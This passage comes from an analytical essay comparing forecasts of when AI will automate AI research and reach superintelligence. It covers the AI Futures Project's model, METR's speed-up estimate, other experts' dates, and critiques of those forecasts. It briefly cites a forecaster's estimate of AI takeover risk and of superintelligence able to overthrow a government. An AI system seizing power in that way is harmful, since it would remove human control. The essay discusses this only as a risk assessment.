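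The full model can also estimate the requirements for an Automated Coder (AC) from METR's time horizon or from revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much a company with an AC would earn. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips the company reserves for customers. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because he chose the inputs for all three, although he did not calculate the results beforehand, and all three use the same projection of capability growth.

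### The forecast that missed

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate by November. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

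A rough calculation with Kokotajlo's August inputs shows how far off it was. If coding uplift starts at 2 and the amount above 1 doubles every five months, uplift reaches about 2.5 by November. Even if AI sped up all research labour by that much, the earlier table on labour uplift gives an overall pace of only 1.3. A pace of 1.7 would take a labour uplift of nearly 6, so the amount above 1 would have had to grow fivefold in three months.

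The December 2025 revision had moved the dates later largely because the group expected less help from AI before full automation, but METR's estimate of that help was surprisingly high. Lifland and colleagues considered errors in both the inputs and the structure of their model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. A result with a probability below 4% under the model could also mean that the measurement is wrong, and METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3.

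The group then used several methods to forecast SAR, all on the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Run the full model many times and keep the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Assume research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Assume each capability point adds more uplift than the last, as it recently has | July or December 2027 |
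| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from keeping only the simulations that reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November. In these runs, the AI's research taste had usually matched a median human researcher's by September, so little progress remains before SAR. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later because the remaining runs were growing more slowly. If 1.7 is an overestimate, this procedure keeps the wrong runs. The methods that give later dates mostly ignore the extra speed that further automation would bring, but they also rely heavily on data from Anthropic.

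All the forecasters concluded that SAR would likely arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They call the situation urgent because they do not think companies are on track to align such a system.

### What other forecasters expect

Several other people have given dates for related milestones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his in his newsletter (Clark, in *Automating AI Research*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave his forecast in an essay (Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He also interviewed Christiano (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*) and hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and the economist-minded AI researcher Ege Erdil (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate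 what we should do next*). The forecasts of Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of DeepMind, appeared in The Free Press Journal in October 2026 and on Digg in November.

| Forecaster | What would exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model that can train its own successor without people | 30% in 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
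| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
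| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |

Patel uses "superintelligence" for roughly what the AI Futures Project calls TED-AI, so he is not forecasting when ASI, in the sense of AI far beyond the best humans, will arrive. Hassabis sets a demanding standard for AGI. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity.

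Besides the 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence, Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. If both figures cover the same period and conditions, they imply about a 30% chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives that soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if companies press ahead as fast as they can, but this forecast has no date. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

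Patel's change of mind is useful because it does not depend on METR alone. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job limited their usefulness. Then AI began solving famous mathematical problems. Critics replied that it still could not ask deep questions or start new fields. Patel argues that this matters less for AI research, because mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work, which can be found by persistently combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose ingredients were available before anyone put them together in 2017. His argument is good for the parts of AI research that have quick tests, but weaker where a test needs a large training run,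 which takes far more resources than checking a mathematical proof.

Clark based his forecast on public benchmarks, and he wrote it when one of the best mathematical results he could cite was 13 solutions from about 700 attempted Erdős problems. Lack of creativity was his main reason for giving 2027 only 30%, so by his own reasoning the results since August make an earlier date more likely. He adds that if the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach has some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. That seems too strong, since he gives such a miss about a 40% chance, and a shortage of chips, a cautious company or a new law could also cause one.

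Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than it sounds, and both said so. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives a one in five chance of an intelligence explosion in the next two years. He also made predictions that people can check sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

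### The case for later dates

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most direct reply to the November forecasts. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then grew less comfortable with them. His most important point is that METR measured only progress within AI research, so its report gives people with long timelines no reason to change their minds about the step from SAR to TED-AI. They usually doubt that a superb AI researcher would soon master other fields, where data are slow to collect. He is right, so the 35–65% for TED-AI needs support that the 2027 date for SAR does not.

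Tadepalli also tests whether a large labour uplift is believable by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. By Ryan Greenblatt's formula, if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, than lose the AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3. The comparison understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and OpenAI may have gained less than Anthropic. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with tenfold or twelvefold gains across all research.

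His third observation is that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although many people believed its internal models were weaker. If AI's help with research already decided who was ahead, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. But following is easier than leading, so a company could catch up even if the leader were accelerating.

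AI companies' forecasts deserve similar scrutiny. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a testable claim and concludes that it is unlikely to come true. The date is now close, and in METR's November tests, AI was still weak at open-ended judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through critical fields over decades, reject the idea of a single date on which everything changes.

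### Surveys and interviews

A large survey gives a broader sample than a list of well-known names, but it goes out of date quickly. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. When the 2023 survey asked when AI could fully automate every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Doing every task and automating every occupation are nearly the same thing, yet the change of wording moved the date by 69 years, so respondents evidently had no settled view. They also answered before AI did most of the work described in the measurements of AI research, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would say now.

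Interviews explain more about why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, from coding assistants to autonomous researchers, but they disagreed about when and how fast it would happen. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

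The people at the companies had seen more of the recent progress, and one former company researcher said that past objections had proved false. But believers are more likely to join such companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they did not choose at random, and held 25 interviews, so their results cannot show how common each view is. The study also gives no average date.

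One frontier researcher in the study planned around METR's time horizon doubling every four months, which would take it to 40 hours after five more doublings. Clark and the AI Futures Project used the same trend, so agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. In 1993 Vinge predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that forecast could still prove right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long given 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. Many people thought both dates extreme when he proposed them, but 2029 is now later than several dates in the table of current forecasts.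 Legg has given 2028 as his date for even odds of human-level AI for more than a decade, so he did not base it on METR's report.

The early pioneers expected AI too soon, but survey forecasts have been too late for some tasks. In 2016, AI researchers expected AI to write a high-school essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT could do that at the end of 2022. Greenblatt's forecast of a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026 also looks too low if METR is right. Because the errors run in both directions, a simple rule such as always adding five years would not correct them.

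The model behind *AI 2027* put a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he thought this had been wise and added a smaller allowance to the new model's dates, but in November he moved his forecast to 2027. Unknown errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early, so they are usually a reason to widen it. Halstead did this in August when he cut his model's probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

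### How much of November rests on one report

Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single source for their revision. Cotra argues that simply extrapolating from it gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that it led many people to shorten their timelines, and adds that they should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies had published.

The speed-up of 1.7 depends on how much faster progress has become and how much of that acceleration AI caused. The public can check part of the evidence on pace, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The table shows the speed-up under different assumptions. The 44% figure comes from Tadepalli's argument that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration.

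| Overall pace | If AI caused 80% of the acceleration | If AI caused 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 1.6 |

METR found a pace of 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Three of the six results are 1.4 or lower, close to the 1.3 that Kokotajlo's August inputs roughly imply. If one of those three is correct, little revision is needed to the August dates, which put the median for an Automated Coder between November 2027 and January 2030. Discarding METR's report would therefore push these forecasters' dates back by a few years at most. They had already arrived at dates in the late 2020s using time horizons, revenue and staff surveys, and the mathematics results had separately persuaded Patel.
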